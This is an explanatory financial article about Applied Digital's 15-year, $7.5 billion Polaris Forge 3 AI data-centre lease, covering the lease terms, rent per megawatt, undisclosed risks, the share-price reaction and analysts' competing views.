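# Applied Digital's Polaris Forge 3 lease and its first gigawatt of contracted capacity

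## The company and how data-centre leasing works

Applied Digital, a company in Dallas, Texas, builds large data centres for artificial intelligence and rents them out. On 20 May 2026 it announced a 15-year lease of Polaris Forge 3, its fourth AI campus, to a hyperscaler, meaning a company that runs cloud computing or AI services from very large fleets of data centres. Applied Digital did not name the tenant. It estimated the rent at about $7.5 billion over the 15 years. The rent covers a building with electricity and cooling. The tenant owns the computers inside, so Applied Digital's business is closer to property development than to computing.

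### From bitcoin to AI campuses

The company began in 2021 by hosting cryptocurrency miners, who run warehouses of specialised computers to earn bitcoin and need a lot of cheap electricity. It changed its name from Applied Blockchain to Applied Digital in November 2022, according to Intrinsic Alpha's company profile, *Applied Digital Corporation*. It still hosts miners. Applied Digital's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator for the year to 31 May 2026, lists two mining sites in North Dakota, with 106 megawatts (MW) at Jamestown and 180 MW at Ellendale, both used by a single customer.

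That customer brings the machines and Applied Digital supplies the site and the power, so the arrangement looks much like the AI leases that came later. The fee depends on capacity, not the price of bitcoin. "As long as they are mining, we are paid," said Wes Cummins, the chief executive, when Applied Digital (2026) published its annual results in July. But the contract is much weaker than an AI lease, because it has only about a year and a half to run and the miner can cut back or leave sooner, subject to notice and some other conditions.

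Applied Digital's AI business is very new. None of its AI capacity was running when the trade publication CRN covered the company's results in October 2025, in *Applied Digital Sales Rise Amid AI Data Center Demand*. The first building, 100 MW at the Polaris Forge 1 campus in Ellendale, opened that month. The company had therefore been operating AI capacity for tenants for about seven months when it announced the Polaris Forge 3 lease.

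Applied Digital also had a third business, which rented space in other companies' data centres, installed its own computing equipment there and sold access to it as a cloud service. On 5 May 2026, two weeks before the lease, Applied Digital combined this business with Ekso Bionics, a maker of wearable robotic exoskeletons, to form a separately listed company called ChronoScale (Applied Digital, 2026). Cummins said that hosting is based on long contracts and predictable returns, while cloud computing "operates on shorter cycles with a different risk profile". The separation is limited so far, because Applied Digital kept about 97% of the shares and still includes ChronoScale's results in its accounts.

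### How a campus gets built and paid for

In its annual report, Applied Digital describes power, secured ahead of demand, as the main constraint on new AI data centres, and it bases most of its pitch to tenants on this. A hyperscaler has plenty of money but can't quickly get a few hundred megawatts at a site of its choosing. The developer therefore starts by finding a site where that much power is available, buying or otherwise controlling the land, and signing an electric service agreement, the contract under which a utility supplies a large customer. The developer pays for this work before it has a tenant. In its results of 8 April, Applied Digital (2026) reported a $100 million loan facility from Macquarie Equipment Capital for this early stage of sourcing, planning and first construction.

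Applied Digital sometimes starts building a campus before a tenant has signed the lease. It broke ground on Polaris Forge 2, its second campus, in August 2025 and signed the tenant in October. At Delta Forge 1, in Louisiana, it broke ground in January 2026 and signed in April. If the talks had failed, it would have needed to find another tenant for a campus already under construction.

The signed lease then helps raise the construction money. Applied Digital holds its campuses through subsidiaries, which can borrow against their buildings and the rent tenants have promised to pay. One subsidiary sold $2.15 billion of bonds for Polaris Forge 2. The company told analysts in October 2025 that it expected loans to cover about 70% of the cost of two buildings at Ellendale, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*. The rest has to come from the company's own funds or from outside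 investors who take a share. Because the rent repays the loans, lenders have good reason to care who the tenant is.

Applied Digital uses the same standard design at each campus and says it can complete roughly 150 MW in 14 to 18 months. It buys in bulk from the same suppliers, including ABB for electrical equipment and Caterpillar for backup generators. The data centres use closed-loop liquid cooling because tightly packed AI chips give off more heat than most older data centres can handle.

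Besides providing the building, Applied Digital charges a fee for fit-out, the work of preparing the halls for a particular tenant's equipment. In the year to May 2026, fit-out brought in $270.6 million and cost $258.1 million to provide, a margin of under 5%. The work ends when the tenant moves in, but the tenant goes on paying rent for 15 years.

Handover comes when a building, or part of one, is ready for service, and it often happens in stages. At Polaris Forge 1, the company delivered the first 75 MW of a 150 MW second building on 30 June 2026, which brought the campus to 175 MW in operation. Delays can be expensive because rent starts later and because, according to the annual report, a tenant may in certain circumstances terminate its lease if construction runs far behind.

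The first Ellendale building earned $44.1 million of base rent in each of the quarters to February and May 2026, or about $176 million a year at that pace. Tenants also reimburse various running costs, including electricity, so a rise in the power price need not reduce the landlord's income from rent. In the year to May, property operating costs outside the reimbursement came to $8.5 million, against base rent of $99.8 million. That leaves most of the rent to pay for the building and the money borrowed to build it.

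The company's results are easier to interpret when these streams are separated. In the quarter to May 2026, Applied Digital reported $203.0 million of revenue from AI hosting, of which only $44.1 million was base rent and $152.4 million was fit-out. Total revenue reached $341.9 million in the following quarter, and *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes the jump to fit-out work at the Polaris Forge campuses. Growth from fit-out work is a sign that tenants are moving in, but it isn't yet the long-term income expected from the leases.

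### Who buys the chips

Applied Digital describes its product as "GPU-ready facilities", which the tenant fills with its own machines. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most AI computing.

The landlord spends less because the tenant supplies the computers, but the cost is still high. Applied Digital put the cost of Polaris Forge 2 at $3 billion for 200 MW, or $15 million per megawatt, excluding the tenant's computers.

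The division matters more for risk. AI chips age quickly, and the price of an hour's computing can fall while the owner is still paying for the hardware. For example, the old cloud business's revenue fell by $12.4 million in the year to May 2026, mainly because the rates it could charge had dropped. A landlord with a 15-year lease isn't directly affected by such a fall. If new chips make the old ones obsolete, the tenant replaces them and goes on paying the same rent. In exchange, the landlord gives up any gain from a jump in the price of computing, which would go to the tenant while the rent stayed the same.

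The building suits the dense, liquid-cooled machines that tenants want now, but Applied Digital acknowledges in its annual report that unexpected changes in technology could alter what customers need. The tenant bears most of this risk until the lease ends, when it passes to the landlord.

### Two ways of counting megawatts

Data-centre developers quote power in two ways, and the figures differ enough to mislead. Critical IT load is the power available to the tenant's computers, while utility power is what the grid must supply to the whole campus. Applied Digital (2026), announcing the Polaris Forge 3 lease on 20 May, gave 300 MW of critical IT load, which it calls the net figure, and about 430 MW of utility power, which it calls the gross figure.

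The second is larger because a campus also has to run pumps, fans, chillers and lighting, and because the transformers and backup systems lose some electricity as heat. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, the energy that enters the site divided by the energy that reaches the computers. A site with no overhead would score 1.0. The projected figure for Polaris Forge 2 is 1.18, according to Parameter's *Applied Digital Secures 5 Billion Hyperscaler Lease for AI Data Center*.

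That doesn't account for all 430 MW, however. If Polaris Forge 3 performed equally well, 300 MW of computers would need about 354 MW from the grid. The remaining 76 MW or so is probably headroom. Power usage effectiveness is normally a yearly average, but a grid connection has to supply enough power on the hottest afternoon, and a careful developer would want some reserve beyond that.

The company states its leases in critical IT load but tends to describe its future sites in utility power. Its annual report, for example, mentions a pipeline of more than 3 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) of utility power. Comparing that figure with the leased capacity without converting it to critical IT load would make the pipeline look too large.

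### What the lease terms mean

Applied Digital's AI leases are take-or-pay, meaning the tenant owes rent for the capacity it has reserved, whether or not it uses it. A tenant that reserves 300 MW and switches on 200 MW still pays for 300 MW. The leases are also non-cancellable, in that a tenant that changed its mind would have to pay everything still due under the contract. However, tenants can terminate over long construction delays, and some customer agreements also let them leave after repeated service failures.

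The base term is the initial lease period, which is about 15 years on all the campuses leased by May 2026. A tenant that took over a building in August 2027 would pay rent until about August 2042.

After the base term, renewal options give the tenant the right, but not the obligation, to stay longer. Polaris Forge 3 has a 15-year base term and three five-year options, so its tenant could leave after year 15 or stay until year 30. The landlord can't compel either choice, so rent from the base term should be kept separate from rent from possible renewals whenever the company quotes both.

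The value of a lease depends on the tenant's ability to pay, which credit rating agencies assess. They rate borrowers they consider unlikely to default as investment grade, which begins at BBB-minus on Standard & Poor's scale. CoreWeave, which rents all of Polaris Forge 1 and sells AI computing, is rated BB, below investment grade. In the spring of 2026 it moved some of its Ellendale lease obligations into a subsidiary as part of a refinancing whose debt was rated A3, well within investment grade. Applied Digital welcomed the change because it gave its own bondholders more security. Applied Digital describes the tenant at Polaris Forge 3 as "high investment grade", which suggests a rating well above the threshold, but the tenant is unnamed, so outsiders can't look up its rating.

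### The campuses leased by 20 May 2026

With the Polaris Forge 3 lease, Applied Digital had tenants for four campuses. The table uses figures from its annual report. The rent is the total the company expects over the base term, excluding renewals. It is not discounted to present value, so a dollar due in 2041 counts the same as a dollar due in 2028.

| Campus | Tenant | Leases signed | Critical IT load | Base-term rent |
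|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1, Ellendale, North Dakota | CoreWeave | May and August 2025 | 400 MW | about $11 billion |
| Polaris Forge 2, Harwood, North Dakota | Unnamed investment-grade hyperscaler | October 2025 | 200 MW | about $5 billion |
| Delta Forge 1, Boyce, Louisiana | A second unnamed hyperscaler, "high" investment grade | April 2026 | 300 MW | about $7.5 billion |
| Polaris Forge 3, North Dakota | Same tenant as Delta Forge 1 | May 2026 | 300 MW | about $7.5 billion |

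CoreWeave's first leases, for 250 MW, were worth about $7 billion. The total rose to $11 billion when it leased another 150 MW in August 2025.

The tenant of Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 has since leased a third campus, Delta Forge 2, with 210 MW and about $5.2 billion of base-term rent. On 23 November 2026, Applied Digital announced an 18-year, 150 MW lease worth about $5.4 billion to another hyperscaler, which it did not name (Faisal, 2026, *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease*).

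## What the Polaris Forge 3 lease says

Most public information about the Polaris Forge 3 lease comes from Applied Digital's own summaries. The company announced the main terms on 20 May 2026 and added the number of buildings, the length of the renewal options and a fuller delivery schedule in its annual report that July.

| Term | What Applied Digital has published |
|---|---|
| Base term | about 15 years |
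| Renewals | three options of five years each |
| Capacity | 300 MW of critical IT load, on about 430 MW of utility power |
| Payment | take-or-pay |
| Rent over the base term | about $7.5 billion |
| Rent with every renewal | up to about $18.2 billion |
| Site | more than 600 acres in "a northern state", with two buildings |
| First operations | August 2027 |
| Delivery | second half of 2027 to second half of 2028 |
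| Intended use | AI training and inference |

Training builds an AI model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. The site covers about 2.4 square kilometres. Fierce Network's *Applied Digital inks $7.5B lease for fourth AI factory campus* noted in May that the company had not said where the site was, but by July Applied Digital said it was in North Dakota.

First operations are expected in August 2027, but delivery continues into the second half of 2028, so the tenant may wait a year or more after the opening for all 300 MW. Applied Digital hasn't said how the capacity is split between the two buildings. If each holds 150 MW, the size of the company's standard design, and the second opens a year after the first, Applied Digital would earn half the full rent in the campus's first twelve months.

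The company has also become less specific about the opening date. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K* (2026), the regulatory filing with its July results, gives the start only as "calendar year 2027". This is weak evidence of a delay, because the filing uses the same wording for Delta Forge 1 and the delivery window in the annual report still includes August.

### One lease or two

The May announcement uses "lease" in its headline but mostly "leases" and "agreements" in the text. The business section of Applied Digital's annual report refers to two leases of about 15 years for a campus of two buildings. Management's discussion and the notes to the accounts in the same report instead describe "a data center lease" signed on 20 May for the full 300 MW.

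The company has used both arrangements before. At Delta Forge 1, two subsidiaries signed separate leases two days apart. At Polaris Forge 2, two subsidiaries signed a single lease for capacity in two buildings. Two leases seem more likely at Polaris Forge 3, since the announcement and the most detailed description of the campus both use the plural. One lease per building would be the natural arrangement, but the company hasn't said whether the leases are divided that way.

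The number of leases matters if something goes wrong with one building. Suppose the first opens on time and the second is a year late. If each building has its own lease, the tenant might have the right to abandon the second while still owing rent on the first, whereas under a single lease the delay could put the whole campus at risk. Contracts can reduce this difference, for example with a clause that counts a failure under one lease as a failure under the other. Applied Digital hasn't said whether these leases have such a clause.

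### The rent per megawatt

Applied Digital publishes the total rent for the base term and not the yearly rent, but a rough yearly figure is easy to work out:

- $7.5 billion over 15 years is $500 million a year.
- $500 million a year for 300 MW is about $1.67 million per megawatt per year.
- Divided by 12 months and by the 1,000 kilowatts in a megawatt, that is about $139 per kilowatt per month.

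The data-centre industry normally quotes rents in the last of these units. The figures are averages over the whole base term and are based on critical IT load, which is what the tenant is renting. Dividing by the 430 MW of utility power instead would give about $97 per kilowatt per month, making the rent look 30% lower than it is.

The average is in line with rent the company already collects. The first Ellendale building earns about $1.76 million in base rent per megawatt per year. The same calculation gives $1.67 million for Polaris Forge 2 and Delta Forge 1, and about $1.83 million for the CoreWeave leases at Polaris Forge 1. CoreWeave had the weakest credit of these tenants when it signed, so its higher rent could reflect that risk, although the buildings and dates also differ.

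Faisal (2026), in *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW*, describes a newer lease that works out at $2 million per megawatt per year, or about $167 per kilowatt per month. That is 20% more than at Polaris Forge 3. The longer term could explain some of the gap, because rents often rise over time and three extra years at the end would pull up the average. But if rents rose by 2.4% a year, the extra years would add only about 4%. Most of the difference must come from something else, perhaps a stronger market for landlords by November or a more expensive building. If it was the market, Applied Digital locked in 300 MW at Polaris Forge 3 for 15 years at a rent that was soon below market.

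### What the renewals add

The larger total, $18.2 billion, assumes that the tenant uses all three options and stays for 30 years. It exceeds the smaller total by $10.7 billion, so nearly 60% of it depends on decisions that the tenant doesn't have to make until the 2040s and 2050s. In the cautionary statement at the end of its announcement, the first risk Applied Digital names is that customers may not renew, in which case "we will not recognize further revenue from such customer under its respective lease".

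The two totals imply that rent is higher in the renewal years, averaging about $713 million a year, or 43% more than in the base term. If the tenant paid $500 million a year throughout, 30 years would cost $15 billion, not $18.2 billion.

One explanation is a steady yearly increase. A rent that started at about $421 million and rose 2.4% a year would total $7.5 billion over the first 15 years and $10.7 billion over the next 15. The first year's rent, about $117 per kilowatt per month, would be well under the $500 million average, and the rent would reach about $587 million in year 15. The other possibility is that the rent stays nearly flat for 15 years and jumps when the tenant renews.

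Applied Digital's annual report allows a partial check, because it includes a table of the minimum rent due each year from all the company's leases combined. The total rises from $2,281 million in the year to May 2030 to $2,300 million in the year to May 2031. Every campus in the table should be fully open by then, so the 0.8% growth probably comes from increases written into the leases. That is too slow for every lease to be rising at 2.4%, which makes some kind of jump at renewal more plausible. This isn't conclusive for Polaris Forge 3, because the table combines all the campuses and leaves out variable increases, which could include any linked to inflation.

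An estimate that assumes $500 million from the start could be nearly $80 million a year too high early on, when the company will have construction debt to repay.

Even if the tenant were certain to renew, the later rent would be worth much less than the totals suggest. The bonds Applied Digital sold in June 2026 pay 7% interest, a reasonable rate for discounting future rent. At that rate, 15 years of rent at $500 million a year would be worth about $4.6 billion on the day the campus was fully open. The 15 renewal years at $713 million a year would be worth about $2.4 billion on the same day, roughly half as much, although their undiscounted total is much larger.

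The renewals are also worth less to the landlord because the tenant decides whether to renew. A tenant will tend to renew when the rent is low compared with the alternatives and leave when it isn't, so Applied Digital is most likely to get the campus back when demand for such buildings is weak and a replacement tenant is hard to find. However, moving 300 MW of computers is disruptive, and a site with a working grid connection may still be scarce in 2042, so a tenant might well stay even at a somewhat higher rent. It is therefore reasonable to expect some renewal income, but not to add $10.7 billion to the contracted rent.

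### What take-or-pay covers

Take-or-pay protects the landlord if the tenant doesn't end up needing the space, which could easily happen over 15 years. The tenant might order too much capacity, lose customers to a competitor or find that more efficient models need fewer machines. If the Polaris Forge 3 tenant left after paying full rent for five years, it would still owe about $5 billion, assuming the rent is the same every year.

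In practice, Applied Digital may not want to enforce this. Its annual report lists the risk that if a customer's use of its equipment fell, "we may be compelled to lower our lease prices in some instances". Tenants must pay in full however much they use, but the company has very few customers and hopes to sign more leases with them. A tenant that wanted a lower rent at one campus could offer to lease another, or threaten not to. The contract gives Applied Digital a strong position to refuse, but the company may still decide that a concession is worth making.

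Take-or-pay doesn't protect Applied Digital if it delivers the campus late. At the average rent, each month of delay to the whole campus would hold back about $42 million. The company would receive that money at the end of the lease if the 15-year term starts at the actual handover, but would lose it if the lease has a fixed end date.

A long delay could cost much more. Applied Digital warns that a customer may be able to claim damages or penalties as well as terminate the lease. If the tenant left, the company would have a partly finished campus and no rent to repay the debt it took on to build it. The risk is smaller once the building is open, but the tenant may still get credits against its rent if the power or cooling fails.

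Leases of this kind can also depend on events outside the landlord's control. According to Faisal, delivery under the November lease is subject to development milestones, utility arrangements and regulatory approvals. For Polaris Forge 3, Applied Digital says its expected delivery dates are subject to construction, permitting and grid-connection risks. That warning is about timing and doesn't establish whether the tenant could leave without penalty if, for instance, a regulator refused an approval, which is a key question for a campus that hasn't been built.

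The last gap is the tenant's own failure to pay. Bankruptcy would weaken even a non-cancellable lease, because US law generally lets a bankrupt tenant give up a property lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent. The limit is rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years. With ten years left at $500 million a year, Applied Digital could claim around $750 million of the $5 billion in remaining rent. It could rent the building to someone else, but if one of the largest AI companies went bankrupt, a replacement would probably be hard to find at that time.

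This risk is remote for a tenant with a high credit rating, but it is greater over 15 years than over one because ratings can fall. It also depends on which company signed the lease.

### What Applied Digital has not disclosed

Applied Digital hasn't said whether the highly rated company behind the Polaris Forge 3 lease signed it directly or guarantees the rent. Large companies often sign leases through subsidiaries, which may have few assets of their own. Without a guarantee from the parent company, the landlord might be unable to recover unpaid rent from such a subsidiary.

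Applied Digital made such a disclosure about its CoreWeave leases. When CoreWeave moved part of its Ellendale lease obligations into a subsidiary in March 2026, it was released from one lease. Applied Digital reported that, in return, CoreWeave gave "springing" guarantees, which take effect only if certain events occur, and had to provide a $50 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't. The letter of credit supports the lease on the first building and would cover a little over three months of that building's full base rent. Investors can therefore judge at least roughly what backs the rent at Ellendale, but they can't yet do so for Polaris Forge 3.

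Applied Digital has guaranteed its own subsidiaries' obligations under the CoreWeave leases, so a claim for a late building could reach the parent company. It doesn't mention such a guarantee in its descriptions of the Polaris Forge 3 lease. A hyperscaler would have good reason to ask for one, because the subsidiary that signed probably owns little besides an unfinished campus.

The remedies for delay are just as unclear. The warnings in the annual report cover the company's leases in general and don't give enough detail to estimate the cost. For Polaris Forge 3, Applied Digital hasn't disclosed the deadline for each building, the length of any grace period, the size of any penalty or when the tenant could leave. Its public description would fit a lease with 60 days' grace or one with 12 months', which would be much safer for the company.

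The company hasn't published the rent for each year or explained how the parties will set the rent at renewal. If prices rose, a rent fixed now would protect the tenant, while a rent reset to the market would share the gain with the landlord. The $18.2 billion total suggests that the lease contains a formula, or at least that the company assumed one. If the tenant had to decide on renewal two years before the end of the term, Applied Digital would have time to find a replacement, but with six months' notice the campus could easily stand empty for a while.

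Both sides have ordinary reasons to keep these terms private. Hyperscalers don't want competitors to know what they pay or where they are expanding, and a developer negotiating its next lease doesn't want to reveal the concessions it made in the last one. Lenders normally read the full contract before they finance a campus, so they can judge the risks much better than shareholders can. If Applied Digital borrows against the Polaris Forge 3 leases, the interest rate will give outsiders some indirect evidence about the terms.

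## The share price and the two readings of the deal

Applied Digital's shares jumped after the company announced the Polaris Forge 3 lease, but had lost the whole gain just over two weeks later. Most analysts who follow the company saw the lease as evidence that it can keep winning large tenants. Skeptics saw the lease as more promised rent that depends on more borrowing.

### The price in the days around the lease

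The shares closed at $39.52 on Wednesday 20 May, already up 7.9% on the day, according to the market-data site MarketBeat (2026). After the announcement they rose more than 7% in after-hours trading, according to *APLD Stock Rallies After Hours On Massive New $7.5 Billion Hyperscaler Lease* (Ashraf, 2026), published at 7:22 p.m. New York time.

On Thursday the shares opened at $42.37, 7.2% above Wednesday's close and near their price in the evening's trading. Two-thirds of the day's gain came after the opening. The shares had reached $45.63 when about 9 million had traded, and they closed at $48.02, up 21.5%. About 41.8 million shares traded that day, 59% more than the daily average (MarketBeat).

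After-hours prices can differ a lot from the next close because few people trade then. Applied Digital is listed on Nasdaq, where the regular session runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. and after-hours trading continues until 8 p.m. Many large funds don't trade after hours. With fewer orders waiting, the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers accept is wider, and a fairly small order can move the price. The people who do trade have also had little time to study the news.

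By Thursday's session, analysts at several investment banks had published higher valuations, which probably brought in more buyers. Short sellers may have added to the rise. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, and a sudden rise can force them to buy quickly to limit their losses.

The gain added about $2.4 billion to Applied Digital's market value in a day. Discounted at 7%, the base-term rent would be worth about $4.6 billion when the campus is fully open. Building 300 MW at Polaris Forge 2's cost per megawatt would take about $4.5 billion, so on these rough figures, construction would use up nearly all the value of that rent. An investor who thought the lease justified the whole gain must also have been counting on something else, such as renewals, lower construction costs or more leases.

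The jump also followed a steep fall. The shares dropped 8.9% to $42.56 on 15 May (ChartExchange, 2026), and by 19 May they were at $36.62. Thursday's close was only about 3% above the price a week earlier, on 14 May.

The shares fell about 4.5% the next day, losing some of the gain. They recovered to a peak of $50.73 on 28 May but closed at $39.62 on Friday 5 June, ten cents above their price before the lease.

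### Other leases and a handover

Three other announcements in 2026 offer a comparison:

| News | Last close before it | First reaction | Next regular trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Forge 1 lease, April | $32.43 | opened 7.3% higher | closed 12.1% higher |
| Polaris Forge 3 lease, May | $39.52 | more than 7% higher after hours | closed 21.5% higher |
| Delta Forge 2 lease, June | $40.95 | nearly 9% higher after hours | about 1.4% higher late the next morning |
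| Handover of 75 MW at Polaris Forge 1, October | $25.38 | opened 0.7% higher | closed 2.7% lower |

The April and October percentages are calculated from daily prices in Stoculator's *Applied Digital Corporation (APLD) NASDAQ* (2026) and YCharts' *Applied Digital Corp. (APLD)* (2026).

In June the after-hours price was well above the next day's price. The shares closed the regular session on 8 June at $40.95 (Rich, 2026, *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Trading 3.4% Higher*). That evening they rose nearly 9% on the Delta Forge 2 news (Bhowmik, 2026, *APLD Stock Surges Nearly 9% After-Hours*). The next day Lincoln (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Stock Price Expected to Rise, Craig Hallum Analyst Says*, described a new $79 price target as 90.18% above the current price. That implies a price of about $41.54, so most of the overnight gain had gone.

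Investors knew that the October handover was coming, and expected news shouldn't move a share price much. A new lease is more of a surprise, so the table isn't good evidence that investors reward new leases and ignore finished buildings.

A bigger problem is that the sector's shares move together. *Applied Digital Falls 4% Despite Bringing 75 MW Online* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Applied Digital was down 4% at midday on 5 October, and so were IREN and Cipher Digital, two other companies that have moved from bitcoin mining towards AI. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies was up 0.5%. After subtracting the peers' fall, none of Applied Digital's fall is left to attribute to the handover.

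News about other companies can move Applied Digital's shares as much as a lease does. The shares rose about 14% on 14 April, more than they did on the Delta Forge 1 lease nine days later. StockStory's *Why Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributes the 14 April rise to a deal between the power-equipment maker Bloom Energy and the software company Oracle.

Large moves are also common for this share. Its closing price changed by more than 10% on eight of the 56 trading days from 2 February to 22 April. The April reaction was therefore not very unusual, but the May reaction was, since only one day in that period had a larger gain. The lease probably did matter to investors in May, but the size of the jump is a poor measure of the lease's value.

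The price has since fallen much further. On 20 November alone, Applied Digital lost 17.8%, while IREN lost 18.0% and CoreWeave 12.0% (24/7 Wall St., *Cipher Digital Breaks to a New Yearly Low at $5.44*, 2026). Applied Digital's shares rose on 23 November, when the company signed its $5.4 billion lease and AI shares generally rallied, but the next afternoon they were at $12.28 (Moadel, *Applied Digital Is Down 33% in a Month*, 2026), about three-quarters below their 21 May close.

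### The favourable reading

Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, calls its model "repeatable". The company already reuses one design and the same suppliers, and now it has a repeat tenant. If each deal makes the next one easier, the Polaris Forge 3 lease is worth more than its own rent, because it makes further leases more likely.

On 21 May, several analysts raised their price targets, which are estimates of where a share will trade, usually in 12 months' time. The investment bank Needham raised its target to $66, according to MarketBeat, six days after setting it at $51. Citizens JMP went from $40 to $60 and Lake Street from $55 to $70.

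After the June lease, Needham raised its target again, to $83, and said it was "pleasantly surprised" by the pace of the company's expansion, according to Asianet Newsable. It expected Applied Digital to keep finding sites and signing tenants for them. Lake Street moved its target to $90 and pointed to contracted rent of roughly $36 billion, or about $2.4 billion a year. That annual rent would be several times the company's revenue at the time.

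Supporters also argue that buildings with power are scarce. Benzinga's *Why Is Applied Digital Stock Moving Higher Tuesday?* (2026) linked the shares' rise to the view that access to power is what limits AI construction. It mentioned commentary that a 1 GW AI campus started in May 2026 might not begin computing until 2030. If new capacity takes that long, hyperscalers will pay well for 300 MW delivered in 2027 and 2028.

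Analysts at B. Riley, another investment bank, put more weight on the company's construction record. Scott (2026) reports in *B. Riley Maintains $75 Price Target On Applied Digital* that they kept their $75 target after visiting Polaris Forge 2 in August. The second building at Polaris Forge 1 had taken 12 months to build, compared with 24 for the first, and its first 75 MW had arrived on schedule. B. Riley also noted that the company was borrowing more cheaply than before, and it expected new leases to carry higher rents. The November lease, which has a higher rent per megawatt, fits that prediction.

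This evidence is more useful than analysts' price targets. Needham's target rose by $32 in less than four weeks, though Applied Digital's buildings had changed very little. Investment banks also often want to sell financing services to the companies their analysts cover, which gives them a reason to avoid harsh ratings. On 28 September, nine analysts had an average target of $60.07 for a share trading at $24.53, and none recommended selling (Google Finance's *Applied Digital Corp* (2026)). Needham and JonesTrading both had targets of $70 on 24 November, when the shares traded at less than a fifth of that.

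### The doubtful reading

The doubters mostly accept that the leases are real, but they object that a signed lease brings in no rent until the building is ready, and that a lot can go wrong before then.

Applied Digital lost about 29 cents on every dollar of revenue, before interest and tax, in the four quarters to August 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Drops 46% In A Year*. Hosting bitcoin miners still supplied more than half of the profit from its business lines. Revenue grew fast, but the growth is little guide to rent because fit-out supplied more than half of the August quarter's revenue. Management expects to bring more than 600 MW into service over the following 12 months, against 250 MW in the previous 12, but Prior points out that this is a target the company hasn't yet achieved.

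Construction also depends on outside financing. Moadel puts the debt at $6 billion and says that it and sales of new shares could keep the share price low. Prior notes that the number of shares has grown by more than 500% in five years, so each one represents a much smaller part of the company.

Prior also warns that the debt exceeds the company's market value, which could be dangerous if lenders become more cautious. The comparison exaggerates how much the company's borrowing has changed, because a falling share price makes the ratio worse even if the debt stays the same. But the fall still hurts a company that needs to raise money. At the May price of $48.02, Applied Digital could have raised $500 million by selling about 10 million shares. At $12.28 it would need to sell about 41 million, or roughly 14% of the shares it had outstanding in September.

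Another worry is that Applied Digital depends on few tenants. The Next Web focused on CoreWeave, which rents Polaris Forge 1 and has a weak credit rating and about $30 billion of debt. If CoreWeave's finances got worse, the rent that backs that campus's bonds would be at risk. This objection is weaker for Polaris Forge 3, where Applied Digital says the tenant has a high credit rating, but trouble at Polaris Forge 1 could make it harder for Applied Digital to raise money for its other campuses.

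Some professional analysts are cautious too. Alexander Haissl of Rothschild & Co Redburn began covering the company on 21 September with a "hold" rating and a target of $22, more than a fifth below that day's close. Stephen Byrd of Morgan Stanley also had a "hold" rating, with a target of $37.50. Haissl's target was the lowest that Google Finance listed, and the shares had fallen below it by late October.

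Short sellers went further and bet that the share price would fall. Barchart reported that Applied Digital was among the most shorted technology stocks in December 2025, several months before the Polaris Forge 3 lease. This is only rough evidence of what investors believed, because some short a stock to hedge other investments and have no strong opinion about the company.

The fall in Applied Digital's shares since May doesn't prove the doubters right. In the month to 24 November the shares fell 33%, while IREN fell 48% and CoreWeave 22%, so much of the decline probably reflects a change in how investors feel about AI companies in general. The price targets that analysts set in May also run until spring 2027, though the shares would have to rise about fivefold from their November price to reach even the $60 set by Citizens JMP.

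### Where the two sides disagree

Four questions divide supporters from doubters:

- **The tenant:** Does a second lease show that a demanding customer is satisfied, or does it mainly make Applied Digital more dependent on that customer?
- **The gigawatt:** How much is 1,200 MW of contracted capacity worth while most of it is still unbuilt?
- **The power:** Will Polaris Forge 3 have enough electricity to open in August 2027?
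- **The money:** Can the company pay for the campus and still leave a worthwhile return for its shareholders?

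## What a second lease with the same tenant shows

Polaris Forge 3 was the second of three campuses that Applied Digital leased to the same hyperscaler in less than seven weeks. Wes Cummins, the chief executive, said in May that this lease "reflects the confidence we've built through disciplined execution". Such confidence would be a useful sign, because a customer of this size can inspect a developer's work much more closely than investors can. But the tenant hadn't yet received a building from Applied Digital, and the two companies had probably been discussing all three campuses since the winter.

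### Three leases in 46 days

Delta Forge 1 is near Boyce, in central Louisiana. Applied Digital bought 672 acres there in December 2025, according to Natchitoches Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site visible from I-49* (2026). In March a local development official, Ralph Hennessy, said the company was in talks with a possible hyperscaler tenant, according to Business Report's *It’s official*. On 23 April Applied Digital (2026) announced the lease and described the tenant as "new", meaning it didn't already rent from the company.

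The Polaris Forge 3 lease followed 27 days later. Applied Digital (2026) announced the Delta Forge 2 lease 19 days after that, giving the location only as "a new southern state".

| | Delta Forge 1 | Polaris Forge 3 | Delta Forge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 23 April 2026 | 20 May 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Location | Louisiana | North Dakota | another southern state |
| Critical IT load | 300 MW | 300 MW | 210 MW |
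| Base-term rent | about $7.5 billion | about $7.5 billion | about $5.2 billion |
| Rent per megawatt per year | $1.67 million | $1.67 million | $1.65 million |
| First operations | mid-2027 | August 2027 | first quarter of 2028 |

The yearly rents are calculated from the totals, assuming 15 years. The slightly lower figure for Delta Forge 2 may be due to rounding, since a total rent of $5.25 billion would give $1.67 million.

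The renewal prices match as well. Delta Forge 2 would bring in about $12.7 billion over 30 years, including about $7.5 billion from the 15 renewal years, or about $2.38 million per megawatt per year. The same calculation for Polaris Forge 3 gives $2.38 million. The tenant seems to have agreed to one price formula for sites in different parts of the country, as one would expect if it had negotiated the leases together.

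Matching base rents alone would be weak evidence of this, because they could just be the market price. The Polaris Forge 2 tenant agreed to the same rent in October 2025. But Cummins told analysts in July 2026 that rents had risen over the previous six months, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q4 2026 Applied Digital Corp Earnings Call*. A landlord starting negotiations in May would probably have asked for more than it got in October. The unchanged rent makes more sense if the companies settled it early in the year, or if the tenant got a discount for taking several campuses.

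### The talks in January

Applied Digital's results call in January 2026 provides more direct evidence. According to Statementdog's transcript, *Applied Digital Corp (APLD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, Cummins said the company was in "advanced discussions with another investment-grade hyperscaler" about locations in the Dakotas and the South. When an analyst asked how many sites and megawatts, he answered "three sites in 900 megawatts".

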